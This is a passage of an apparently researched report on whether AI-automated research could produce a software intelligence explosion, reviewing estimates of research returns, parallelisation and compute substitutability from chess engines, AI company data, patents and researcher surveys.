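Li and colleagues describe these numbers as illustrations, not forecasts. The size of an "idea" has no clear counterpart in real data, and the λ of 1.40 is unusual. It means that ten times as many researchers make progress 25 times as fast, so there is no parallelisation penalty. Lowering λ to 0.6, with the same r and starting speed, moves the date without luck from 17 months to 39.

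If each improvement doubles the software, the expected time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. As the doublings get shorter, the range shrinks in months but stays just as wide relative to the expected time left.

Big, irregular improvements also make an explosion hard to detect. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement, knows exactly how fast progress would accelerate in an explosion, and must distinguish that acceleration from steady exponential growth with at most a 5% chance of error either way. If each improvement adds 1%, detection takes about 6.6 months on average and leaves about ten months before the singularity. If each improvement doubles the software, detection takes 17 months and leaves less than two months. A real observer would know much less and would need longer.

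Uncertainty about r spreads the dates even more than luck does. Chan and colleagues cite a 90% range for r of about 0.73 to 2.09. Li and colleagues fit a distribution to that range and find a 74% chance that r is above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7% chance of waiting more than ten. The average wait is infinite, because r might be barely above 1.

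The same paper models a company moving some of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety. Moving a constant share only delays the singularity. Moving half of them makes the wait 2.6 times as long with a λ of 1.40, but only 1.5 times as long with a λ of 0.6, because extra researchers add less when λ is lower. Preventing the singularity requires moving a growing share. With Chan and colleagues' values, growth stays exponential if the share rises to 47% when software is ten times as good as at the start and 85% when it is a thousand times as good.

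A fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research prevents a singularity, as in Ord's and Burtsev's models, but growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the total number of doublings itself doubles about every six months in the long run.

Whether these simulations end in a singularity depends mainly on whether the modeller included a ceiling or a delay. In the table, "central case" means the middle values of Davidson and Houlden's inputs.

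| Simulation | λ | σ | Ceiling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* | 0.7 | Below 1 | Takeoff ends at full automation | About 3 years from 20% to 100% of tasks |
| Davidson and Houlden, all draws | About 0.6 | 1 | 6 to 16 factors of ten | 57% chance of 3 years of progress in one, 18% chance of 10 |
| Central case | 0.6 | 1 | 11 factors of ten | About 4 years of progress in the first year |
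| Central case without a ceiling | 0.6 | 1 | None | Singularity after 11 months |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Part of each sector's returns | Bottlenecks examined separately | None | Singularity within 6 years |
| Li and colleagues, each improvement a doubling | 1.40 | Labour is the only input | None | Singularity after 10 to 32 months |
| Li and colleagues, three-month delay | 1.40 | Labour is the only input | None | Very fast growth, no singularity |

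## What past progress shows about returns to research

Nobody can yet observe r, the returns to research effort, when AIs do the research, so forecasters estimate it from past research by humans. They compare how fast a field's software improved with how fast its research effort grew.

### Dividing two growth rates

The simplest method assumes a steady path, on which software efficiency and research effort both grow at constant percentage rates, g_A and g_R. Three lines then lead from the research production function to r:

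g_A = δ·R^λ·A^(−β)

0 = λ·g_R − β·g_A

r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

The second line describes how the logarithm of the first changes over time. Its left-hand side is zero because g_A is constant.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) studies computer vision, among other fields. Between 2012 and 2022, the efficiency of training vision systems doubled about every 9 months. The paper's estimates imply that the number of researchers publishing on the subject doubled about every 13 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 13/9 times for each doubling of research effort, so r is about 1.4.

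The division gives only r, the ratio of λ to β, so modellers who need both exponents have to assume one of them. *GATE* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's model of the whole economy, assumes a λ of 0.4 for software, takes an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' work, and divides λ by r to get a β of 0.32. With a λ of 0.8, the same r would give a β of 0.64.

A longer record doesn't help separate the exponents if research effort and software keep rising together. In the American data that Bloom and colleagues used, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974. Erdil and colleagues calculate that 67 years of such data are about as useful for estimating the exponents separately as three years of uncorrelated data would be. They can't rule out from these data alone that λ is zero, which would mean extra researchers had no effect.

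### A chess engine and four other kinds of software

Erdil and colleagues produced the first systematic estimates of r for software. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine. They converted gains in its playing strength into equivalent reductions in computing time, counting about 100 Elo points (the units of chess ratings) as one doubling of efficiency. They measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran each day to see whether proposed changes made the engine stronger.

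The number of tests did not rise in step with efficiency, so the data, unusually, allowed separate estimates of the exponents λ and β. Between 2013 and 2024, λ was about 0.39 and β about 0.48. A λ of 0.39 means that ten times as many tests a day made progress about 2.5 times as fast. The resulting r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is slightly below the threshold of 1, but not by enough to rule out a value above it.

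Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in tests would give an r of 2.4, much higher than the fitted estimate. The ratio overstates r because Stockfish was not on a steady growth path. With the fitted exponents, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year. The rest was temporary, and some of it came from a sudden jump in 2020, when Stockfish began to use a neural network to judge positions. Estimates for AI could have the same error, because the available data rarely allow anything better than dividing two average growth rates.

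Even the lower figure may not describe researchers alone very well, because each test takes computer time as well as a developer's idea, and r here measures what happens when both increase. Developers may also run more tests when they expect quick gains, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

For four other kinds of software, the same paper had only an average rate of improvement over several years. It measured research effort by the number of people who wrote relevant papers. It started with very wide ranges for the exponents and used the average rate to narrow them.

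| Field | Efficiency doubles every | r from dividing growth rates | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming (a method for finding the best plan under constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

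All four medians are above 1, but only the interval for SAT solvers excludes values below 1. That field also has the weakest data on output. Its two-year doubling time is based on the usual two-year doubling time for hardware and another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

Epoch AI's summary of the results, *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, gives chess more weight than the other fields because the chess data are much better. It also points out that the vision figures measure training efficiency and the reinforcement learning figures measure how much practice a system needs. The feedback loop depends on the cost of running an AI researcher, which may fall at a different rate from either.

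### From published papers to company budgets

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied the same approach to language models in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) and updated the estimates for vision and reinforcement learning. Their central values for r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09 for vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Taken at face value, these numbers make a software intelligence explosion look more likely than not.

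Ho and Whitfill doubt that the estimates should be taken at face value, because they rely on paper counts to measure research effort. Much of the work at AI companies never leads to a paper, and ideas move between fields. For example, language models use residual connections, which let information skip layers of a network. This technique owes a lot to computer vision research, which a count of language papers leaves out.

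Leaving some researchers out of the count biases the estimate of r only if their numbers grew at a different rate from those counted. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies. If so, counting only company researchers would overstate the growth of research effort and underestimate r.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a more direct measure, using data from OpenAI for 2022 to 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, which are growth rates of 1.3 and 0.85 in logarithms. To combine the two, they weighted each by its share of research spending. This is correct if the company divides its budget efficiently, so that an extra dollar achieves as much whether it goes to researchers or to chips. In 2024, OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing, which gives computing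 a share of 59%. A broader calculation gives about 75%, and they settled on 67%:

g_R = 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 ≈ 1.15

They assumed that software efficiency triples every year, a growth rate of 1.1. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives an r of about 0.96.

This r applies when labour and computing power grow together. On fixed hardware the return is α·r, where α is the weight on labour. Here α is one third, the share of the budget that goes to researchers, which divides every estimate by three. The company estimate falls to about 0.3, and the three based on papers fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. On these figures, AI research on fixed hardware would keep slowing down.

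The size of this cut depends on how easily researchers can replace computing power, which is still disputed. By comparison, Davidson and Houlden's central value for α·r is 1.2.

### How fast AI software improves

An estimate of r also can't be more reliable than the estimate of software progress it uses. The threefold rate that Ho and Whitfill used comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models to estimate how much the computing power needed to reach the same performance fell each year. The model treats every laboratory's software as equally good at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho calls this assumption clearly false and cites Whitfill's argument that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

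Progress may also have been faster, because the threefold figure leaves out improvements made after the main training run, such as teaching a model to reason step by step. Forethought compared that figure with the cost of running a language model of a given quality, which halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Eth and Davidson chose a rate between the two and assumed that efficiency doubles every six months, or fourfold a year. Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

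New algorithms may account for only a small part of such rapid progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. Ho finds so large a gain hard to explain by differences in the models' design and thinks much of it came from better data. One source of better data is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. DistilBERT, which was trained this way, kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of the training compute.

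Gains from data may be harder to repeat during a software explosion. Distillation needs a larger model to learn from, and somebody has to train that model first. Companies also spend billions of dollars on data and training environments, and measures of research effort based on papers or staff leave out this spending. But AI systems could learn to write and filter training data themselves, so these obstacles do not rule out an explosion.

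### Gains that needed larger training runs

Some measured software progress may have come from more computing power. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the period. Most innovations less than doubled efficiency. Together, the innovations they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient as with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before the Transformer. Adding published estimates for innovations they did not test still left the total gain below 100-fold.

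They then compared the two kinds of network at different sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a low level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the computing power of 2023, they estimate that the switch to an early Transformer made training 352 times as efficient. A better balance between model size and training data multiplied efficiency by a further 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the doublings in efficiency that they could reconstruct.

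If this is right, an estimate of r from past data is probably too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. The company can still discover new algorithms, but it can't get more out of old ones by training larger models. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the difference with a series of modern language models, each larger than the last but all built the same way. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a standard Transformer.

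Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which a model's capability is min(A, T)·T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, capability stays at T² and better algorithms add nothing until the company gets more computing power, no matter how productive its AI researchers are.

The evidence for scale dependence is limited. *Algorithmic progress in language models* allowed for it in some versions of its statistical model and found the effect negligible. The later experiments test the question more directly, but their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters. The extrapolation to 2023 extends to more than 100,000 times the computing used in the largest LSTM experiments. Ho also notes that AI capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data.

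The next table shows how much this disagreement matters for r. It uses Cunningham and colleagues' assumption that staff and computing power both triple each year, so research effort triples whatever weight each is given. The two rates in the first rows also come from them, and are their reading of the experiments on scale.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | r | α·r with α = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
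| 1.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| 2.5-fold | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 0.83 | 0.28 |
| 3-fold | *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| 4-fold | Forethought | 1.3 | 0.42 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI, best guess | 2.1 | 0.70 |
| 50-fold | Epoch AI, top of the 80% interval | 3.6 | 1.2 |

Plausible rates of efficiency growth imply values of r from well below 1 to well above it. With a labour weight of one third, α·r would exceed 1 only if efficiency grew more than 27-fold a year, which is within Ho's range but far above the best guess.

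### A tenfold pace in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues expect faster progress based on the same evidence. They conclude from Ho and Whitfill's central estimates that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they call the data limited and the model stylised. They calculate that if r stayed at those levels after full automation, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half.

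The calculation uses the average exponents from the three fields, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. Since λ − β is 0.39, each doubling of software raises the growth rate by 31%, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Progress becomes ten times as fast after about 8.5 doublings. The first takes 4.5 months, which is the recent pace, and rounding up to nine gives:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

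With these exponents, all later doublings together would take about two more months, so the projection ends shortly before the equation reaches a singularity.

The projection assumes that AI already does all the research, that neither computing power nor data runs short, and that research effort grows in proportion to software quality. It is cautious in one respect, because it starts from today's pace and leaves out any immediate jump when millions of AI researchers join the work.

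The 17-month figure also depends on λ, which the data hardly constrain. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues give λ a 90% interval of 0.29 to 6.0. Ho and Whitfill consider values above 1 unrealistic and put more trust in the ratio. With a λ of 0.6 and the same r, progress would take about 37 months to become ten times as fast. With the original exponents and a labour weight of one third, it would never become ten times as fast, because each doubling would take almost 1.5 times as long as the last.

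Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the growth of computing power has probably biased estimates of r upwards, but they also give reasons why r could be higher than estimated. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after the main training run and treat a more capable AI only as a larger number of researchers, which may understate its value. The estimates are also based on training efficiency, while the cost of running AI may be falling faster. The price of reaching a given level of performance has dropped between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though cheaper hardware explains some of this.

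Better company data would narrow the range, but automation is also making r harder to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run AI for coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave the compute used to run AI out of their calibration because no company publishes how much of its research budget goes to it. Even with that figure, estimating r by dividing growth rates could mislead. Stockfish's software was improving faster than its research effort could sustain, which made r look too high. At AI companies, research effort may now be growing too fast for software progress to have caught up, which would make r look too low.

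## Whether researchers can replace computing power

Three of Ho and Whitfill's four estimates of r are above 1, but all four fall well below 1 when adjusted for a fixed supply of chips. The adjustment assumes that σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and experimental compute, is exactly 1. A lower σ would cap research effort, while a higher one would let AI researchers make up for missing chips. AI researchers also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues treat these two uses as separate inputs, either of which could run short.

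### Evidence from outside AI research

Epoch AI used a σ of about 0.7, a manufacturing estimate from a 2014 study by the economists Oberfield and Raval. In the passage that Forethought quotes, Epoch says it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself. The other economic estimates that Forethought mentions range from about 0.45 to 0.87, so they all imply a ceiling.

Tom Davidson, in Forethought's reply, doubts that factories are a good guide to AI laboratories. A laboratory can test an idea on a small model before training a large one, while a washing-machine factory has no equivalent shortcut.

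Epoch AI also points out that software and hardware have historically improved at similar rates. Better hardware may let researchers explore more complex algorithms, in which case software progress would slow if the supply of chips stopped growing. But the two could improve together without one depending on the other, since investors fund both chips and researchers when a field looks promising. The link could also come from training rather than experiments, if larger training runs get more out of old algorithms, as Gundlach and colleagues found.

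### What four companies bought

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate using data on AI companies themselves. They used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method infers σ from how companies respond to prices. If companies minimise their costs, then:

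ln(C/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

C is research computing, L is the number of employees, w is the wage and p is the price of a unit of computing. When computing gets ten times cheaper relative to wages, companies use five times as much of it per employee if σ is 0.7, and 380 times as much if σ is 2.58. The constant can differ between companies, so the estimate comes from changes within each company over time.

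The estimate is 2.58, which would make chips and researchers easy to substitute. However, experiments may have to grow along with the largest models to remain informative. Whitfill and Wu therefore repeated the calculation with a different input, the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This number is proportional to research computing divided by T, the computing that the company uses to train its models, and it adds a term to the equation:

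ln(C/L) = σ·ln(w/p) + (1−σ)·ln T + constant

The estimate of σ is now −0.10. In theory, σ cannot be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more experiments.

The table gives both main estimates and some of the checks, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Raw computing power | Near-frontier experiments |
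|---|---|---|
| Main estimate of σ | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| Same, allowing for errors in the data | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Using local wages to isolate price changes | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The result reverses because computing got cheaper while near-frontier experiments got more expensive. For example, if computing becomes ten times cheaper and training runs grow a thousandfold, an experiment of near-frontier size costs 100 times as much as before. Over the decade, the four companies' spending shifted from wages towards computing. If the relevant input is raw computing power, this shift suggests substitution, because the companies bought much more computing as it became cheaper. If the relevant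 input is near-frontier experiments, the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on them even as they became more expensive, which suggests that they could not do without them.

Better software does not relieve a shortage of near-frontier experiments, because it makes the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor. A company could avoid this only by keeping its largest models at the same level for a while and using the efficiency gains to run more experiments.

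The choice of input therefore matters a great deal for an intelligence explosion. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is above 1, an explosion requires r to be above 1, the usual threshold. If σ is below 1, their model allows an explosion only when β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find. They consider a negative β fairly implausible.

### Problems with the company data

Whitfill and Wu say it is not obvious which version is right and warn that the data are unreliable. Their only source for spending on research computing was a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied this ratio to every company and year.

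That assumption is most damaging to the near-frontier version. If research computing is always a third of training computing, the input that matters, the number of near-frontier experiments, never varies in the data. Training computing, T, also appears on both sides of the equation, which helps to explain why the equation fits so well. Whitfill and Wu concede that this estimate could be badly wrong.

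The same assumption weakens their argument for the near-frontier version. They reason that if raw computing power were the right input, adding T to the equation should not change σ, and they find that it lowers σ from 2.58 to −0.10. But they calculated C from T, so adding T would probably change σ whichever version was right.

The estimate for raw computing power has a different problem. Computing got steadily cheaper over the period, so it is hard to separate the effect of prices from that of anything else that changed steadily. Companies were also learning that larger models work better and would have bought more chips even at constant prices, which would make σ look too high. The data from 2020 onwards give a lower estimate, with enough uncertainty that σ could be below 1. Using local wages to isolate price changes gives nearly the same result as the main calculation, but it doesn't show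 whether companies bought chips because they were cheaper or because they had become more useful.

In one of Whitfill and Wu's checks, σ for raw computing power is 0.89. They describe all their checks as giving similar results, but in their own theory it matters greatly whether σ is above or below 1. This check changes how they calculate the price of computing. If the price fell faster than they first assumed, companies responded less strongly to each percentage fall, and σ is lower. There is good reason to think it did fall faster, because better software lets the same chips run more experiments, which rental prices for chips don't reflect. A σ of 0.89 corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, in the middle of the range Forethought considers most likely. With equal weights, it would cap research effort at roughly 300 times its starting level.

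The other data are rough too. The staff counts include people who do no research, many wages come from job postings and salary websites, and the mix of chips at each company is partly guessed. The method also seems to miss most research computing. For OpenAI in 2024, it implies spending of about $30 million, compared with a reported $1 billion. The omission would not bias σ if the method missed the same proportion every year, but nobody knows whether it did.

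### Davidson's replies to Epoch

Davidson's objection that Epoch extrapolates far beyond the data is fair, but it applies equally to his own preferred values. AI research has been through a period in which the mix of researchers and computing power changed enormously, and that period would provide a better test.

In the discussion below Forethought's essay, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimated that computing power for AI experiments grew about 100-million-fold in 13 years, while research labour grew 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If σ had been 0.71 throughout and both inputs had mattered equally at the start, computing power would now be so abundant that 1% more of it would raise research effort by only about 0.02%. Companies would then spend almost nothing on research chips, but OpenAI spent more on them in 2024 than on salaries. Whitfill replied, correctly, that a rising ratio of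 chips to people proves little by itself, because chips also got much cheaper. But if σ were below 1, chips' share of research budgets should have shrunk as they got cheaper.

Davidson accepts that Greenblatt's argument is evidence against a low σ for raw computing power, but finds it less convincing for near-frontier experiments, whose number has probably not grown. He guesses that effective research labour has grown perhaps tenfold in a decade, after allowing for duplicated work and less able recruits. With a σ of 0.71 and a fixed number of experiments, 1% more labour would still raise research effort by about 0.3%. The history of AI research is therefore consistent with a low σ if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input.

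Davidson answers that researchers may not need experiments of that size, because they can extrapolate from smaller ones. But a one-time improvement in extrapolation would not sustain an explosion. If researchers learn to get the same information from runs a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but after that the number stops growing. Informative experiments would have to keep shrinking relative to the largest models.

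Some techniques also fail at small scale. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews about full automation with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. One of them suggested that training on human feedback might not improve GPT-2, even though it works on GPT-3 and GPT-4. If so, a laboratory that ran only small experiments could have dropped this method, which made chatbots useful.

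Davidson also argues that near-frontier experiments can't be a tight bottleneck, because the world's capacity to run them has fallen over the past ten years without slowing software progress. This is suggestive, but growth in the number of researchers could have made up for the loss. Individual companies may also have kept up their own experiments while the total fell. Whitfill and Wu can't test this with their data, because they assume that the number of near-frontier experiments at each company stayed constant.

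Better researchers could also choose better experiments. For *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked eight current or former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best researcher with one where everyone was as good as the median. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast at the first company, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better choice of experiments. If this is even roughly right, talent can make up for a lot of missing computing power. Whitfill and Wu's estimates can't capture this effect because they treat all employees as equally able. But the gain has a limit, because researchers can't do better than the best possible choice of experiments. One of Forethought's interviewees thought that competent researchers were already close to that limit. Another thought that a few experiments are worth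 far more than the rest, so better choices would help greatly.

Finally, Davidson cites Charles Jones's hypothesis that σ is low only in the short run, until companies find new ways to use abundant labour. Reorganising a factory can take years, but fast-thinking AI might reorganise a laboratory in days. However, the new research methods would also need testing, which may require the same scarce chips. Davidson notes that AI could in principle replace experiments by working through a neural network's arithmetic in its own reasoning. Since AI itself runs on chips, this would use far more computing than running the experiment.

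These replies justify doubts about a σ of 0.7 but don't establish a higher value. Davidson himself gives only a 10–40% chance that software alone will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year, despite the bottleneck.

### What researchers expect

Kokotajlo and Lifland report an informal poll of six AI safety researchers. The median respondent expected to work 40% more slowly with a tenth of their computing power, but only 18% faster with ten times as much. This asymmetry is consistent with a σ below 1, and fitting the constant-elasticity function to the two answers gives a σ of about 0.6. This is close to the figure for manufacturing, but it depends on the answers of six people. If the median respondent had expected to slow down by 15% instead of 40%, the fitted σ would be 1.

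Safety research often needs less computing than work on the largest models, so Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that researchers at the frontier would keep only 40% of their speed, not the poll's 60%. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has only a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. Using the 40% figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this reduces progress per hour of thought to 22% of its usual level, so overall progress becomes about 7 times as fast instead of 30. The poll's 60% would imply about 14 times. Both speed-up estimates assume that each further cut in computing reduces progress by the same proportion, which is true only if σ is 1.

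In March 2024, Forethought's interviewees considered the same 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden later modelled, with 30 copies of each employee thinking 30 times as fast. In the interviewees' scenario, computing power for experiments keeps growing at its usual rate. Most interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. The table shows how much faster they expected overall AI progress to be, and how much they thought two improvements would speed up the experimental part of a project.

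| Researcher | Overall progress | Experiments without bugs | Smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 to 3 times | 30% faster | 5% faster |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 2 times | More than from fixing bugs |
| 3 | 20 times | 2 to 5 times | 10 times |
| 4 | 2.5 to 10 times | 2 to 5 times | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 to 10 times | 5% faster | 15–20% faster |

These five people disagree about as widely as Epoch and Davidson do. A 900-fold increase in labour raises research effort about 5-fold if σ is 0.71 and 30-fold if σ is 1, before any parallelisation penalty. The comparison is loose because the interviewees were not thinking of a fixed supply of chips. They also came from Forethought's professional networks, and Forethought considers them most representative of researchers who expect rapid progress.

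The answers also depend on how the interviewer asks. Kokotajlo and Lifland calculate that the interviewees expected about a 5-fold speed-up on average when asked directly, but listed separate gains that multiply to about 14-fold. Similarly, when Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied separate gains from superhuman AI researchers in their own forecast, they got a 417-fold speed-up, which they rejected as too high in favour of 25-fold.

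Researchers can probably judge what they would do with somewhat more or less computing power, because many of them have experienced such changes. An older survey by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that more AI researchers named talent than computing power as a limit on which projects they pursued. Extra labour would therefore have been useful at the time, but nobody has worked in a company with 900 times as much labour.

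### A company with slower researchers

Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, try to get around this lack of experience by imagining less labour instead of more. They compare three companies with the same total computing power:

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
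| Ability | Nobody above today's median | As today | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. Greenblatt, the essay's main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match what SlowCorp achieved. He argues that if losing this much labour makes research at least ten times slower, a similar gain should make it at least ten times faster. His best guess is a factor of 20.

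The argument assumes that gains and losses are roughly symmetric, but this depends on σ. With a σ of 1 and equal weights, a hundredfold cut in labour makes research effort ten times smaller, and a hundredfold increase makes it ten times larger. With a σ of 0.71, the cut makes effort about 26 times smaller, while the increase makes it only 4 times larger. Someone who believes in a tight bottleneck can therefore agree that SlowCorp would make very little progress and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

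Greenblatt and Lifland acknowledge this possibility and compare it to growing wheat, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times as much would hardly help. They doubt that AI research is like this, because the computing power it uses has already grown more than ten-million-fold without becoming useless. A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* objected that the number of near-frontier experiments, which sceptics consider the real bottleneck, did not grow over that time.

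Their other defence is to imagine aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people but have the same chips. If the aliens concluded that faster researchers would hardly help, they would be wrong, since human companies do much better than theirs. There is no obvious reason why faster thinking should stop helping at exactly the human level. In the discussion below Forethought's essay, Davidson suggests a sceptic could reply that computing power is already scarce for human researchers, who keep asking for more chips, while the aliens would have more than they could use. He finds this reply rather implausible, because the aliens could still use extra chips to search automatically for better designs.

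The thought experiment is useful for checking whether someone's beliefs are consistent, but its numbers are guesses by people who already expect large speed-ups.

### Randomised budgets

An experiment could measure σ directly. Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they improve software. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials. Random budgets would remove the main weakness of the company data, in which spending on chips rose at the same time as everything else.

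To estimate σ, the experiment should vary labour as well as computing power. The table assumes equal weights and shows how much a tenfold increase in labour would raise research effort for teams with the original computing budget and for teams with ten times that budget.

| σ | Original computing budget | Ten times the computing budget |
|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 2.4 times | 4.1 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 3.2 times |
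| 2 | 4.3 times | 2.3 times |

σ is below 1 if extra researchers help more when chips are plentiful, and above 1 if they help less. Experimenters could use AI agents as the researchers, which would let them vary the amount of labour a thousandfold instead of twofold.

Such a trial would not show whether experiments have to grow with the largest models. Ho and Whitfill therefore also suggest testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs keep working in large ones. Raw computing power is the better measure of what researchers need if these algorithms usually work at full scale, while the number of near-frontier experiments is better if they often fail. The final test would require a training run as large as those of the leading companies, which very few organisations can afford.

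## Parallel research in patents and R&D spending

Randomised trials could also measure the parallelisation exponent, λ, if they varied the number of researchers. For now, most of the evidence on λ comes from outside AI. Economists have spent decades estimating how patents and productivity respond to research and development (R&D), and their estimates of λ are mostly lower than the values in AI forecasts.

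### Estimating λ from patents

Taking logarithms of the research production function gives an equation that economists can fit to data:

ln(new ideas) = constant + λ·ln R + (1−β)·ln A

Economists usually count patents as new ideas, or infer new ideas from productivity growth. Research effort, R, is the number of researchers or the amount spent on R&D, and A is the stock of existing knowledge. Suppose two countries have the same stock of knowledge, and one does twice as much research as the other. If that country produces 15% more patents, λ is 0.2, and if it produces 62% more, λ is 0.7.

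Two such countries are hard to find, because a country that does a lot of research today usually did a lot in the past and so has a large stock of knowledge. Following one country over time doesn't solve the problem. Between 1952 and 1990, the number of patents that France, Germany, Britain and the United States each granted to their own residents showed no trend, although research effort grew. Either the extra researchers added nothing, or ideas got harder to find as fast as research effort grew.

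Comparing companies or industries provides more variation but introduces other errors. Companies hire more researchers when a field looks promising, so patents may rise because of the opportunity rather than the hiring, which makes λ look too high. A company that doubles its research may also win patents that its rivals would otherwise have won, so its own patents rise by more than the industry's total. Other errors make λ look too low. For example, when R&D budgets grow faster than the supply of scientists, part of the money goes to higher wages rather than more research.

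Kortum (1993), in *Equilibrium R&D and the patent-R&D ratio*, studied the relationship between patents and R&D in the United States from 1957 to 1989. Growth economists often cite the paper for a λ between 0.1 and 0.6. Ten times as much research would produce 26% more inventions at the bottom of that range and four times as many at the top. Patents per dollar of R&D can fall even if researchers are no less productive, because companies may patent a smaller share of their inventions or spend more on each one when larger markets make inventions more valuable.

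Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published estimates of λ in a meta-regression, which uses the results of earlier studies as its data, and found an average of around 0.2. They also found some evidence that the published results are not a fair sample of all results (publication bias). If journals are more likely to publish clearly positive findings, as they often are, the true average is even lower.

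However, estimates tend to be higher in studies that measure effort by labour, the closest counterpart to a workforce of AI researchers. They are also higher in studies that use instrumental variables, which isolate changes in R&D with an outside cause, such as a new tax credit. Both findings suggest that 0.2 is too low. Studies that cover only rich countries, which employ the most researchers, give lower estimates. This may mean that λ falls as the research workforce grows, but rich countries also differ from poor ones in many other ways.

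Neves and Sequeira also analysed estimates of how much existing knowledge helps new research, which is 1 − β in the equation. Their average, in *Spillovers in the production of knowledge* (2018), is around 0.8, so β is about 0.2. Combined with a λ of 0.2, this gives an r of 1, the threshold for a self-sustaining acceleration. But neither average comes from AI software, and r is very sensitive to the 0.8 figure. If it were 0.7, r would be 0.67, and if it were 0.9, r would be 2.

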